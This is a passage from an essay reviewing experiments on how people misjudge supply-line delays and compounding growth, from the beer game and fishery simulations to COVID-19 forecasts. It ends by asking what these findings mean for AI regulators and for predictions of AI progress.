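If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The fraction of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week is a, and b is the corresponding fraction for the supply line. The ratio b/a, called β, is the weight the player gives a case on order relative to one in stock. The player counts cases on order in full when β = 1 and ignores them until they arrive when β = 0.

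The target supply line is above zero because beer keeps leaving the stock. By Little's law, a player who needs four cases a week and waits four weeks for them should always have 16 on order.

Sterman estimated these values from each player's orders. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders, so it describes most players well, whether or not they thought in these terms. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players gave the supply line more than two thirds of its full weight. By a rough estimate, players also seem to have aimed for a supply line of about eight cases, half of what they needed even before demand doubled.

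In the example with 60 units in stock, a manager with a β of 0.34 who orders the whole remaining gap each week would end with 155 units. But the beer game players were also cautious, with an average a of 0.26. A manager with both values would end with 107 and might never notice the mistake. The same mistake does far more harm in the beer game, because one player's excess orders become the next player's demand, and a supplier who runs out makes the customer's wait longer.

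Two of the factories show how much the weight matters. At one, the player ordered about two thirds of any shortage each week and ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's rose to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases when few orders were coming in. At the other factory, the player counted the supply line in full and ordered about a third of any shortage. Its distributor's orders were more erratic, peaking at 50 cases, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

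### Are the other players to blame?

Ordering too much can be sensible if you expect your supplier to run out or your customer to panic. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, call this coordination risk, meaning that the result depends on several people's decisions and nobody can be sure what the others will decide. If coordination risk explains the swings in orders, we can learn little from the beer game about how well people handle delays.

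In Sterman's companion experiment, reported in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), 49 students, scientists, economists and executives each played alone, running the part of a simulated economy that makes capital goods, such as machines. They had no time limit and could see every quantity on the screen, including the supply line. The only thing they didn't know was how much the consumer goods industry would order in future. It ordered 450 units in each of the first two periods and 500 in every period after that.

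The score was the average gap between production capacity and the production needed, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19, and the average score was 591, or 31 times the optimum. One player's score of 8,229 raised the average, but without that player it was still 23 times the optimum, and the best player scored four times the optimum. In 27 of the 49 games, the estimated weight on the supply line was zero or too small to distinguish from zero.

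People therefore neglect the supply line even when they have full information and no other players to worry about. This experiment also contained a feedback loop that the players handled badly. Making machines takes machines, so ordering more capacity adds to demand and, in the short run, widens the gap between demand and capacity that the player is trying to close.

One player built far too much capacity and then waited decades of simulated time for it to wear out. When capacity had fallen to 570 units, the player ordered 60 to replace what would wear out next, expecting to settle just above the 500 that the consumer goods industry wanted. But the sector had to fill that order too, so demand rose to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and a second boom began. Since a tenth of capacity wears out each period, the stable level is 500 plus a tenth of itself, or about 556.

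Sterman also had a computer apply the average player's ordering rule to this economy. Capacity overshot and cycled repeatedly, much as it had for the players. When Sterman removed the feedback, so that orders no longer added to demand, the same rule brought capacity smoothly to its new level. People may use the rule because it works well for a firm too small to affect its own market.

Other researchers repeated the beer game without the ordinary business reasons for erratic orders. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players how customer demand was distributed, and the bullwhip effect remained. Croson and colleagues then tested two ways to reduce it, one of which was to give players extra stock as a buffer against each other's behaviour. An earlier version of their paper, *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2004), reports that both methods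 reduced the swings without eliminating them, and that neither made players pay more attention to the supply line. Other players' behaviour therefore seems to make the swings bigger, but people neglect the supply line for some other reason.

### Is the benchmark fair?

Sterman set the beer game benchmark by having a computer play the game with the ordering rule and search for the values that produced the lowest cost. The search could test many values against the actual pattern of demand, while the players had one attempt and did not know future demand, so even good players could look bad by comparison.

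In this case, hindsight gave the computer little advantage because it helped only in choosing a fixed target for stock and supply line combined. The best values were a = 1, β = 1 and a forecast that never changes. A player who used them would top up to the target every week, which after the first order means ordering whatever the customer has ordered since the last top-up.

The benchmark assumes that all four players behave this way. A sensible player with three erratic teammates would still have high costs, so the tenfold gap measures team performance and probably overstates a typical member's errors.

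Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* used a one-player game and much cruder benchmarks. Students at a German business school managed the production of pump parts for 26 simulated weeks. They knew all the costs and that production took three weeks. Customers ordered about 1,000 parts a week, fewer if deliveries were late and more if service was good.

A tuned version of Sterman's rule would have earned about €8,500 more than it cost, because good service attracted extra sales. A simpler rule, which needs no tuning, is to start making exactly as many parts each week as customers have just ordered. That would have cost €146,905, and 33 of the 72 students with usable results did worse. Twenty-seven students did worse than they would have by making 1,000 parts a week until week 22, whatever happened. Neither of these two rules depends on hindsight, except perhaps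 in the choice of when to stop.

### Does understanding accumulation help?

Strohhecker mainly wanted to test whether people control stocks badly because they don't understand how stocks accumulate, as many researchers had assumed. After the game, the students did five stock-flow tasks, including versions of the bathtub and department store tasks, and scored 49% on average.

Students who did better on these tasks also had lower costs in the game, but the relationship was modest. Task scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in costs, with a standardised coefficient of −0.31. For 63 of the students, Strohhecker also had intelligence test results and grades in economics and business courses. When he adjusted for these, the coefficient shrank to −0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

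Understanding accumulation may still be useful. Students with higher intelligence scores also tended to do better on the stock-flow tasks, and 63 people are too few to separate the effects of the two reliably. Intelligence might help people in the game by helping them understand accumulation, in which case adjusting for intelligence hides a real effect of that understanding. But even without the adjustment, about nine tenths of the variation in costs had to come from something other than understanding accumulation.

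### Does delay do harm on its own?

Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, tested delay separately from feedback and nonlinearity (production responding unevenly to players' decisions). They asked 24 engineering students in Istanbul to bring a stock of T-shirts to 200 and hold it there for 40 simulated days. In the basic game, a change in production took effect at once. Eight students then played versions with delays of 2 to 11 days, eight played versions with feedback between stock, sales and production, and eight played versions with nonlinearity.

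Any delay makes some deviation from the target unavoidable, because the player's actions have no effect at first. Özgün and Barlas calculated the smallest possible deviation for each version of the game and subtracted it from the students' scores. Students still did worse with a delay than without one. The difference was very clear compared with the basic game they played at the end, but weaker compared with the one they played at the start (p = 0.08). Neither feedback nor nonlinearity made scores significantly worse.

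Students facing a delay typically saw the stock rising above 200, cut production to the minimum, saw no effect and kept it there. By the time the cuts took effect, the students had made so many that the stock fell far below the target. This is the mistake from the first example in reverse, with several days' worth of cuts in the supply line instead of orders.

The students knew there was a delay but not how long it was, whereas Özgün and Barlas used the exact delay to calculate the best possible result. Some of the harm may therefore have come from uncertainty about the delay. But most of the 49 players who ran Sterman's economy gave their supply line little or no weight even though they could see it on the screen, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

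An older experiment seems to contradict this one. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), MIT students adjusted production to keep a stock near zero, while production also affected sales. Diehl varied how strong that effect was and whether it came immediately, after two periods or after four. The score was the lowest possible cost divided by the student's cost, so a perfect score was 1. Students averaged 0.70 when production had no effect on sales and about 0.48 when the effect was strongest. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

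Only nine students finished Diehl's experiment, so it could have missed an effect of delay. Their decisions also changed the stock right away, and only a side effect on sales was delayed, whereas in the T-shirt game the decisions themselves took effect late. Feedback was also more likely to do harm in Diehl's experiment, because in the T-shirt game it mattered little once the stock was close to 200, and most students got there quickly.

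Diehl and Sterman (1995) later studied both factors again in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Özgün and Barlas list this study among the experiments in which delay worsened performance and also among those in which the strength of feedback mattered. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that a delay between a decision and its effect on the stock does harm. The harm from feedback seems to depend more on the details of the simulation.

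Practice helps to some extent. Fu and Gonzalez found that people got significantly better at the beer game when they played it repeatedly, contrary to earlier claims that people can't learn such tasks. In the T-shirt game, all three groups improved with practice. When they returned to the basic game at the end, the students who had practised with feedback or nonlinearity beat their first scores, but those who had practised with delays did not. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), by Mark Paich and Sterman, participants improved on average over repeated trials, but complex feedback hurt their performance as much as before.

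### Orders that nobody adds up

Real managers have advantages over someone moving pennies around a board, such as order books and more time, and Sterman finds it implausible that individual managers forget what they have ordered. He suggests instead that firms fail to account for each other's supply lines. When several developers each decide to build offices in the same city, each knows about its own building but may not know about the others. Markets with long delays and poor information about competitors' plans, such as commercial construction and electronic components, are among those most prone to boom and bust. Sterman offered this explanation as a hypothesis that needed evidence from real firms.

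The supply of computing power for AI shares some of these features. Laboratories and cloud companies place large orders well in advance, and outsiders have to estimate the total. Anyone who judged the industry's capacity only by the chips already running would miss those sold but not yet installed. No experiment has tested whether people who make decisions about AI make this mistake.

For most overseers of AI, the closest equivalent to placing an order is deciding to hire evaluators or write a rule, which also takes time to have an effect. If overseers behaved like the players in these games, they would at first do too much. An agency that saw no improvement after its first set of rules might add a second set before the first had time to work, and end up with more regulation than it wanted.

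## How far do people underestimate compounding growth?

If you put $100 in an account that pays 9% a year, you will have $237 after ten years. You might expect only $190 if you multiply the first year's $9 of interest by ten. That calculation leaves out the interest earned on earlier interest. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) uses these figures to illustrate exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage per period.

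The linear guess of $190 is a fifth too low, and faster growth makes the error much larger. In the earlier example of a stock that gains 50% a year, the linear guess after ten years is 600, about a tenth of the true value of 5,770. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year for three years, they would rise almost 16-fold, while a linear guess would put the rise at 5.5-fold.

### Two formulas for a biased guess

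Most people's guesses are neither linear nor correct, so researchers use formulas to describe how far off they are. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria proposed an early one in 1975. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, give it in roughly this form, where r is the true growth rate and t the number of periods:

believed value = m × starting value × (1 + r)^(kt)

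The original letters are α for m and β for k. Someone with accurate beliefs has m = 1 and k = 1. A k below 1 means the person takes in only part of the exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that, in the 1975 experiment, k was about 0.20 for most people who saw the growth as a series of numbers and about 0.04 for those who saw a graph. If m is 1, people with a k of 0.20 expect a quantity to take five times as long to double as it really does, so something that doubles every year would seem to them to grow by about 15% a year.

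Levy and Tasoff's formula has one parameter, also called α but with a different meaning. They imagine a person who thinks that only a share α of the interest earns further interest, while the rest sits under a mattress:

believed value = starting value × [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt]

An α of 1 means a person estimates the growth correctly, and an α of 0 means they expect it to be linear. Someone with an α of 0.53 would expect the $100 to become about $202.

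Schonger and Sele describe the same model more simply, as a weighted average of the true value and the linear guess. That version gives $215 for the same α, which is not very different. But for the stock that grows 50% a year, Levy and Tasoff's formula gives about 1,280 and the weighted average about 3,340. An α of 0.53 can therefore mean a large error or a moderate one, depending on the formula.

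Levy and Tasoff have several objections to the 1975 formula. It implies that people with a low k make mistakes even after one period, before any compounding. It also poorly predicts people's guesses about shrinking quantities. Something that loses 10% of its value a year has 59% left after five years. A linear guess is 50%, and Levy and Tasoff find that people do guess too low, but the formula with m = 1 and k = 0.20 predicts a guess of 90%.

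The second objection depends on the value of m. In the original version, m multiplies the value in every period instead of once. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students shrinking series that started at about 1,000, the median student had an m of 0.92 and a k of 0.54. These values imply a guess of 50% in the example above, the same as the linear model. For a quantity that halves every year, they imply that 10% is left after five years. The true figure is 3%, and a linear guess would be below zero. So people seem to expect too little to remain after a slow decline and too much after a fast one, and neither simple formula with a fixed parameter fits both patterns.

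### When people know the growth rate

The cleanest test is to tell people the growth rate and ask for the result. Schonger and Sele ran this test in March 2020 with Swiss university students, mostly in fields such as law, medicine and architecture. One group of 116 read that 974 people in a country had an infectious disease and that the number was growing by a given percentage a day. They had to estimate, without a calculator, what the number would be after 30 days.

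| Daily growth | Linear guess | Median answer | Correct answer | Students who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3,604 | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| 26% | 8,571 | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |

Both median answers are above the linear guess, so the typical student allowed for some compounding. At 26% a day, though, the median answer was only 1.5% of the correct one. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median answers correspond to an α of about 0.5 for the slower growth and 0.3 for the faster. Studies of savings accounts may therefore understate how badly people misjudge things that grow much faster.

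The students earned the same fee regardless of accuracy, and few people can calculate 1.26 to the power of 30 in their heads. Another group, who read how long the number took to double, made much smaller errors. These results show how bad quick intuition is, but someone with time and a spreadsheet might do far better.

Levy and Tasoff's survey comes closer to those conditions. They paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to financial questions. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Even so, 96% had an α below 1, the median was 0.53, and about a third had an α of 0, meaning they ignored compounding completely. Neither age nor education was correlated with α.

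Going from an α of 0 to 1 was also associated with 62% more life savings, after adjusting for income, education, age and other factors. An earlier study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) found a similar pattern in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983. As Levy and Tasoff summarise it, households with more bias had more short-term debt relative to income, less of their wealth in shares, and lower net worth.

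Stango and Zinman measured the bias with a single survey question and did not pay for accuracy, so their measure is probably noisy. Levy and Tasoff's result is stronger because they asked several questions, paid for accuracy, and found an association in the same direction. But neither study shows that the bias made people poorer. People may learn about compound interest because they have savings, and people interested in money may both save more and answer such questions better.

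### The 1975 experiment

Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people growth that had already happened, without telling them the rate, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. If that continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980.

Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in the 1975 experiment, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

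It is hard to say which answers are correct, because people may assume different patterns of growth. In 1977 the psychologist Gregory Jones suggested that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as t² and t³, instead of an exponential. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the view that people recognise exponential growth but get its parameters wrong. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five numbers in the example and reaches 4,353 in 1980. A quadratic through the last three reaches 1,483. The first answer is below half of 22,026 and the second is below a tenth, but someone could give either without miscalculating.

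The 1975 participants had to infer the pattern themselves, so the figures of 90% and two thirds and the k values of 0.20 and 0.04 all mix mistakes about the pattern with mistakes about how fast it compounds. None of these numbers is therefore good evidence of how large the bias is.

The evidence for the bias doesn't depend on the 1975 results. Levy and Tasoff, and Schonger and Sele, collected their own data and avoided ambiguity about the pattern by telling people the growth rate. Stango and Zinman used a version of the 1975 formula, but fitted it to answers from household surveys. A formula can be useful even if the experiment that introduced it is hard to interpret. Timmers and Wagenaar's work is less independent because, although they recruited new students, they interpreted the answers with the 1975 model and compared them with the 1975 results.

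Discarding the 1975 experiment would remove a widely quoted estimate of the bias, but most of the evidence that the bias exists would remain. Very large errors also appear elsewhere, such as in the Swiss students' answers about growth of 26% a day.

### Predicting COVID-19 cases

*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2021) compared people's predictions with real outbreaks during the pandemic. The researchers recruited 334 people in 43 countries through an online platform. Participants saw three weeks of case numbers from an unnamed country and predicted the next two weeks. The data came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, and participants never saw data from their own country. They could earn a bonus for predictions within 5% of the actual numbers.

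| Part of the outbreak | Week | Median prediction | Actual cases (average of four countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 521 | 1,540 |
| Early | 5 | 1,081 | 9,189 |
| Later | 4 | 9,500 | 17,450 |
| Later | 5 | 18,000 | 55,934 |

Banerjee and colleagues put the median underprediction at 42% for week 4 and 46% for week 5. These percentages are on a logarithmic scale, so they understate how far off the predicted case numbers were. If cases rose tenfold, someone with a bias of 42% would expect them to rise only 3.8-fold. The predictions curved upwards less than the real data, though they weren't quite linear.

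People in countries with at least 1,000 cases had a larger bias than people in countries with fewer than 100. This is surprising if seeing an outbreak grow teaches people about exponential growth. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the worse-hit countries may have been tired of the subject, but their evidence is indirect. As with savings, the link between bias and safety behavior is only a correlation. People with a larger bias reported following safety advice less overall, although they wore masks more.

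Part of the underprediction may come from the choice of countries rather than from bias. The researchers chose four countries that they already knew had large outbreaks. Three weeks of early data can't show whether a country will have a large outbreak, so a sensible forecaster who allowed for milder outcomes would also have guessed too low on average for these four. Experiments that state the growth rate don't have this problem.

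In another COVID-19 experiment, by Ryan and Evers (2021), participants also generally predicted too little growth. But in the Swiss experiment, about a third of the students who saw the 9% growth rate did not underestimate the result, so the typical error is a poor guide to any one person's answer.

### Do people know that they are bad at this?

A spreadsheet can calculate compounding growth accurately, so the tendency to underestimate it would matter less if people knew when to use one. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found that people were overconfident in their answers to questions involving exponential growth and in their ability to answer such questions with a spreadsheet.

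Their 2012 paper describes a way to measure this overconfidence. Participants answered questions for money and said how much they would give up to replace their answer with the correct one. Their mistakes cost them $13.94 on average, but they offered only $5.76. Anyone who expected to lose $13.94 should have been willing to pay about that much, and more if they disliked risk or effort. The offers imply that participants expected to earn 74% more than they did.

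*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) at first seems to contradict this. Business students answered 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. After each answer, they estimated the chance that they were within 10% of the truth, and they were strongly overconfident. But on average they also offered too much for the use of a calculator.

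The two results are compatible because buying a correct answer removes every mistake, while buying a calculator removes only arithmetic mistakes. Someone who doesn't know which numbers to multiply will use it to get a precise but wrong answer. Cordes and colleagues found that how much students would pay for the calculator had little to do with how much it helped them on that question. People can thus trust both their intuition and their tools too much.

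Knowing about the bias is not enough to prevent it either. At the end of Schonger and Sele's experiment, 83% of the students who had seen growth rates thought most other participants had guessed too low when the growth rate was 26% a day. They were right, but 90% of them had also guessed too low. The question came after they had given their own answers, so it may have prompted some of them to think of the bias for the first time. Still, if regulators or the heads of AI laboratories respond similarly, a general warning that people underestimate exponential growth might lead them to doubt other people's forecasts more than their own.

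### Two errors that can cancel out

Exponential growth bias is a mistake about how large a growing quantity will become, while stock-flow failure is a mistake about how a stock depends on its flows. People show stock-flow failure even when nothing is growing exponentially, as in the department store task. Someone can make either mistake without the other, and one can raise an estimate while the other lowers it.

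Suppose a firm has 50 AI servers, ten of which it added in the past year. If it doubles the number it adds each year and retires none, it will add 20, 40 and 80 over the next three years and will then have 190.

| Mistake | Expected additions | Reasoning about the stock | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 80 | 50 plus 140 | 190 |
| Exponential growth bias | 20, 30, 40 | 50 plus 90 | 140 |
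| Correlation heuristic | 20, 40, 80 | Additions rise eightfold, so servers do too | 400 |
| Both | 20, 30, 40 | Additions rise fourfold, so servers do too | 200 |

The correlation heuristic fails here because the firm acquired most of its servers before the doubling began. If its additions had always doubled, it would have only about 20 servers now and 160 in three years, which really is eight times as many.

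Someone who makes both mistakes is off by only ten servers. If a course taught that person about compounding but not accumulation, their estimate would rise from 200 to 400.

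## Do experts and officials make the same errors?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public with no special knowledge. Regulators and the heads of AI laboratories know their field, and they work in organisations that can check their judgment. Researchers have tested whether knowledge reduces these errors, though often with trainees instead of experienced professionals. The evidence on whether organisations reduce them is mostly indirect.

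### Medical students and the drip

Doctors deal with accumulation every day. A patient on a drip gains fluid from the drip and loses it as urine, and the doctor has to keep the total within safe limits. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, relabelled the department store graph so that the same two lines showed a patient's fluids or one of three other medical processes. Two other versions, one about body weight and one about the original store, required no medical training. The researchers gave each version to about 30 medical students and 30 students from a non-medical school in the same city, 360 people in all.

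| Version | Medical students who found the highest point | Other students who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Body fluids | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | 14% | 13% |
| Blood glucose | 6% | 0% |
| Body temperature | 7% | 3% |
| Body weight | 47% | 30% |
| People in a store | 69% | 27% |
| All versions | 29% | 13% |

The medical students did better overall, including on the question about the lowest point (23% against 14%). But their largest advantage was on the store problem, which has nothing to do with medicine. This suggests the two groups differed in something other than medical knowledge. The medical students volunteered for an unpaid online survey, while the others filled in a paper form for a candy bar, so the medical students may have been more motivated.

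Two of the medical versions were also odd tests of medical knowledge. The glucose graph showed the production of glucagon, which raises blood sugar, and insulin, which lowers it. Hormone production isn't an amount of sugar entering or leaving the blood, so a student who knew physiology had some reason to reject the bathtub analogy. The temperature graph had a similar problem because it showed attempts to stay warm and to cool down. Only five of the 121 students who saw either graph identified when blood sugar or temperature was highest.

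The fluids version is the fairest test because fluid flows in and out, as in a bathtub. Training may well have helped on this version, but two thirds of the medical students still got it wrong. Students with more years of medical school did no better than those with fewer. The students averaged only a year and a half of training, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced doctors.

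### People trained in growth

Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments in which people estimated how much an economy would grow. At growth rates above 1%, both experts and laypeople clearly guessed too low, though the experts' guesses were closer. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, the "experts" were students with relevant training, so these experiments did not test working economists. Prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on their estimates but did not improve them.

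One task asked participants to estimate total growth over 25 years at 5% a year. The correct answer was 238.64%, and around nine in ten participants guessed too low, according to figures quoted by Econlib (2009), an economics website. When Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked people how they had reached their estimates, about a third had multiplied the yearly rate by the number of years, which would give 125% here.

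A question raised on Econlib is whether people would have made the same mistake about algae. If so, the problem would be arithmetic rather than ignorance of economics. Wagenaar and Timmers ran a similar test in 1979. They showed people a simulated pond as duckweed spread across it exponentially and asked when it would be full. People underestimated the growth there too. Knowing a subject therefore probably helps mainly when it brings practice with compounding, so an engineer who understands exactly how an AI model works may be no better than anyone else at guessing what 2.5-fold yearly growth leads to.

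Epidemiologists and statisticians get practice with compounding. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians or epidemiologists. Both groups predicted the total number of deaths and infections in the UK by the end of the year, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

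| | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Median forecast of infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Range for deaths contained the outcome | 36% | 16% | 10% | |
| Range for infections contained the outcome | 40% | 12% | 8% | |

Teichman and Zamir cite the infection forecasts as evidence that experts have an advantage. The experts' median was 16 times the public's, but many members of the public may have been thinking of confirmed cases, which were far fewer than infections. That would also explain why the public's median guess was that 40 of every 1,000 infected people in the UK would die, when the later estimate was about 12. The question about total deaths was harder to misread, and the experts' median answer to it was only one and a half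 times the public's and still well under half the true number.

The experts were also overconfident. They expected about 75% of their ranges to contain the outcome, but only 36% or 40% did.

None of this measures exponential growth bias cleanly, because the number of deaths by December depended on lockdowns and a second wave, which nobody could have worked out in April from a growth rate. The survey does show that experts who know the mathematics can still make quick judgments that are much too low. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a similar pattern among British healthcare workers in March 2020, who predicted better than other people but still inaccurately.

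### Fishing boats and reindeer

Economists usually explain overfishing as a tragedy of the commons, in which each boat owner keeps the whole gain from an extra catch while all of them share the loss of fish. Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian researcher in system dynamics, suspected that people would overfish even without that conflict of interest. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) reports an experiment in which 83 people, mostly from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone, with exclusive rights to it.

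They still built too many boats, with on average 60% more fishing capacity than was optimal and a fish stock 15% below its best level. Moxnes thinks the likely cause is that people misjudge feedback. This could happen because nobody had fished the simulated stock before, so early catches could include fish that had accumulated over many years as well as each year's new growth. A manager who builds enough boats for those catches will have too many once the accumulated fish are gone.

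This is better evidence about professionals than the results from medical students, because most of the participants worked in the trade. But the 60% figure also includes the other participants, so it doesn't show how much experience in the trade helped. *Not only the tragedy of the commons* (2000), a later summary of four such experiments, reports that participants overinvested and overused the resource even though no commons problem existed.

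In one of these experiments, reported in Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, 48 people set yearly quotas for the number of reindeer in a Norwegian district where earlier overgrazing had depleted the lichen.

Their goal was to earn as much as possible over the long run, which required a deep cut in the herd so that the lichen could recover.

Every participant kept too many reindeer. The average participant earned 29% of what the best policy would have earned, half earned less than a tenth of it, and the top participant came within 7%. After a small cut in the quota, the lichen keeps shrinking if the herd still eats more than grows back, just as carbon dioxide keeps building up while emissions exceed absorption. A manager who expected the lichen to recover might conclude that cutting the herd doesn't work. Moxnes found that participants mostly reasoned as if the situation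 were static, which could explain why some changed their quotas in the wrong direction and others cut them too slowly.

Half the participants received exact figures for how fast the lichen would regrow at each level. Even they earned only 43% of the possible income, compared with about 15% for the rest. Real managers rarely have such exact figures. An explanation of how the lichen system worked made no significant difference. The paper doesn't report whether the participants had any experience with reindeer, so this experiment is weaker evidence about professionals than the fishery experiment.

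### Legislators and their voters

Teichman and Zamir argue that exponential growth bias makes the law systematically late in responding to fast-growing risks. Legislators and officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or they may understand it but answer to voters who don't, and who resent making sacrifices now to prevent a harm that still looks small. Teichman and Zamir expect the delay to be worst for new or rare risks, because nobody has experience with them.

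Better modelling would help an official who misjudges the growth, but would do little for one who already has the right forecast and fears losing an election.

The evidence for the bias in individuals is good, and there is some evidence that it could affect policy through voters. In an American experiment in March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues had some participants work out the spread of the coronavirus in five three-day steps instead of one 15-day jump. This reduced their bias and increased their support for social distancing. The result shows that correcting people's view of growth can change what they want from government, at least in a survey.

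There is much less evidence about legislators. Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 research included members of a Pennsylvania legislative committee, but as explained above, it is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

Teichman and Zamir support their claim that the bias delays laws with examples, chiefly COVID-19 and climate change. They say that strong causal claims are impossible and that the examples are only consistent with their argument. One study they cite estimated that the United States would have avoided about half of its reported COVID-19 deaths up to early May 2020 if social distancing had begun a week earlier, but this doesn't show why the delay happened.

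Some of Teichman and Zamir's examples fit other explanations just as well. New York's mayor put off closing the schools until the city's head of disease control threatened to resign. The mayor had expert advice, so the obstacle may have been the harm that closing schools would cause, or doubt about whether it would work. Teichman and Zamir don't compare how quickly governments respond to fast-growing and slow-growing risks of similar size and cost, which would be a better test. They mention AI in a single sentence, as an exponentially growing technology that regulation may fail to keep up with, so their argument applies to AI only by analogy.

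They also consider judges, who may find a strict measure disproportionate, and could strike it down, if it comes while the harm is still small. But Teichman and Zamir don't want governments to treat every fast-growing thing as an emergency, since it is hard to tell early on whether growth is exponential or when it will slow.

### Can an organisation do better than its members?

There are good reasons to doubt that errors people make alone in a laboratory persist in a government department or a large company. Organisations have spreadsheets and employ people to build models, they discuss decisions before making them, and they can learn from their mistakes. Every study of exponential growth bias that Teichman and Zamir reviewed tested individual decisions, so none shows whether the bias persists in organisations with these advantages.

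Modelling can change government policy. In March 2020 the British government was inclined to wait before responding to the pandemic, but it moved to a national lockdown after Imperial College researchers published a report projecting the effects of the virus's exponential spread.

Feedback also helps. Teichman and Zamir describe an experiment in which people predicted the next number in a growing series 100 times and learned the right answer after each prediction. Their predictions were very accurate. In another study, Israelis estimated the effects of inflation better than Canadians did, possibly because they had lived through very high inflation and watched prices compound.

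But long delays make this kind of feedback scarce. When people in the prediction experiment had to forecast two steps ahead before seeing the answers, their errors were about ten times as large, though still small. Someone who forecasts quarterly chip sales learns the result within months, while a regulator whose rule takes three years to have an effect waits that long for a single result. By then, so much else has changed that it may be impossible to tell what the rule did.

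Tools help only if people choose to use them and use them well. Levy and Tasoff found that people tend to be overconfident about compound growth. In the experiment by Cordes and colleagues, the more confident students were in their answers, the less they would pay for a calculator. Foltice and Langer found in an earlier experiment that a calculator can make errors larger when people trust a wrong formula over common sense. A large organisation can reduce the problem of overconfidence by making modelling routine, so that it happens even when people feel sure of their answers.

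People sometimes forecast epidemics better than models do. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared human and model forecasts of influenza or COVID-19. People tended to predict cases better than the models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, however, the combined forecast of several models predicted deaths better than the combined human forecast. This may be partly because deaths follow infections after a delay, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

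Moxnes (2009), in *Are advice adhered to?*, acknowledges that real decision-makers may get policy advice that people in laboratory experiments lack. But this advice can conflict. Moxnes distinguishes "populist" advice, which reflects the usual misperceptions, from advice that is close to the best policy. A decision-maker who shares the misperceptions may well find the populist advice more sensible.

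Teichman and Zamir therefore favour permanent expert bodies that give advice even when politicians don't think they need it. Their model is Britain's Climate Change Committee, which has a legal duty to advise the government on emission limits for each five-year period, while elected politicians make the final decision. A similar body for AI could make sure someone does the calculation. It would still depend on its modellers' assumptions, and ministers could ignore its advice.

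None of these experiments studied its participants as overseers of AI. Overseers seem most likely to make the same errors when one person judges quickly without a model, or when the results of a decision take years to appear. They seem least likely to make them in routine forecasts that a trained team makes often and checks against the outcome.

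## Have people misjudged the growth of AI capability in this way?

AI systems have repeatedly reached milestones well before most forecasters expected. Exponential growth bias is an obvious possible explanation, but there are others, and few researchers have tested whether the bias caused these errors.

### Direct tests

The most direct test is Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), which reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they concluded that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI. They also found that people reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress, even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

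The university's announcement illustrates how badly intuition handles doubling with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. It gives the value of the doubled penny as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation, had already tested both ideas in six online studies. In one, 213 Americans estimated when computers had first done, or would first be able to do, each of 12 tasks. Computers had already done four of the tasks, such as beating a professional at poker, by the time of the study in 2017, but the median guesses for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. The participants clearly hadn't kept up with news about AI, but someone can miss that news without misjudging any growth rate.

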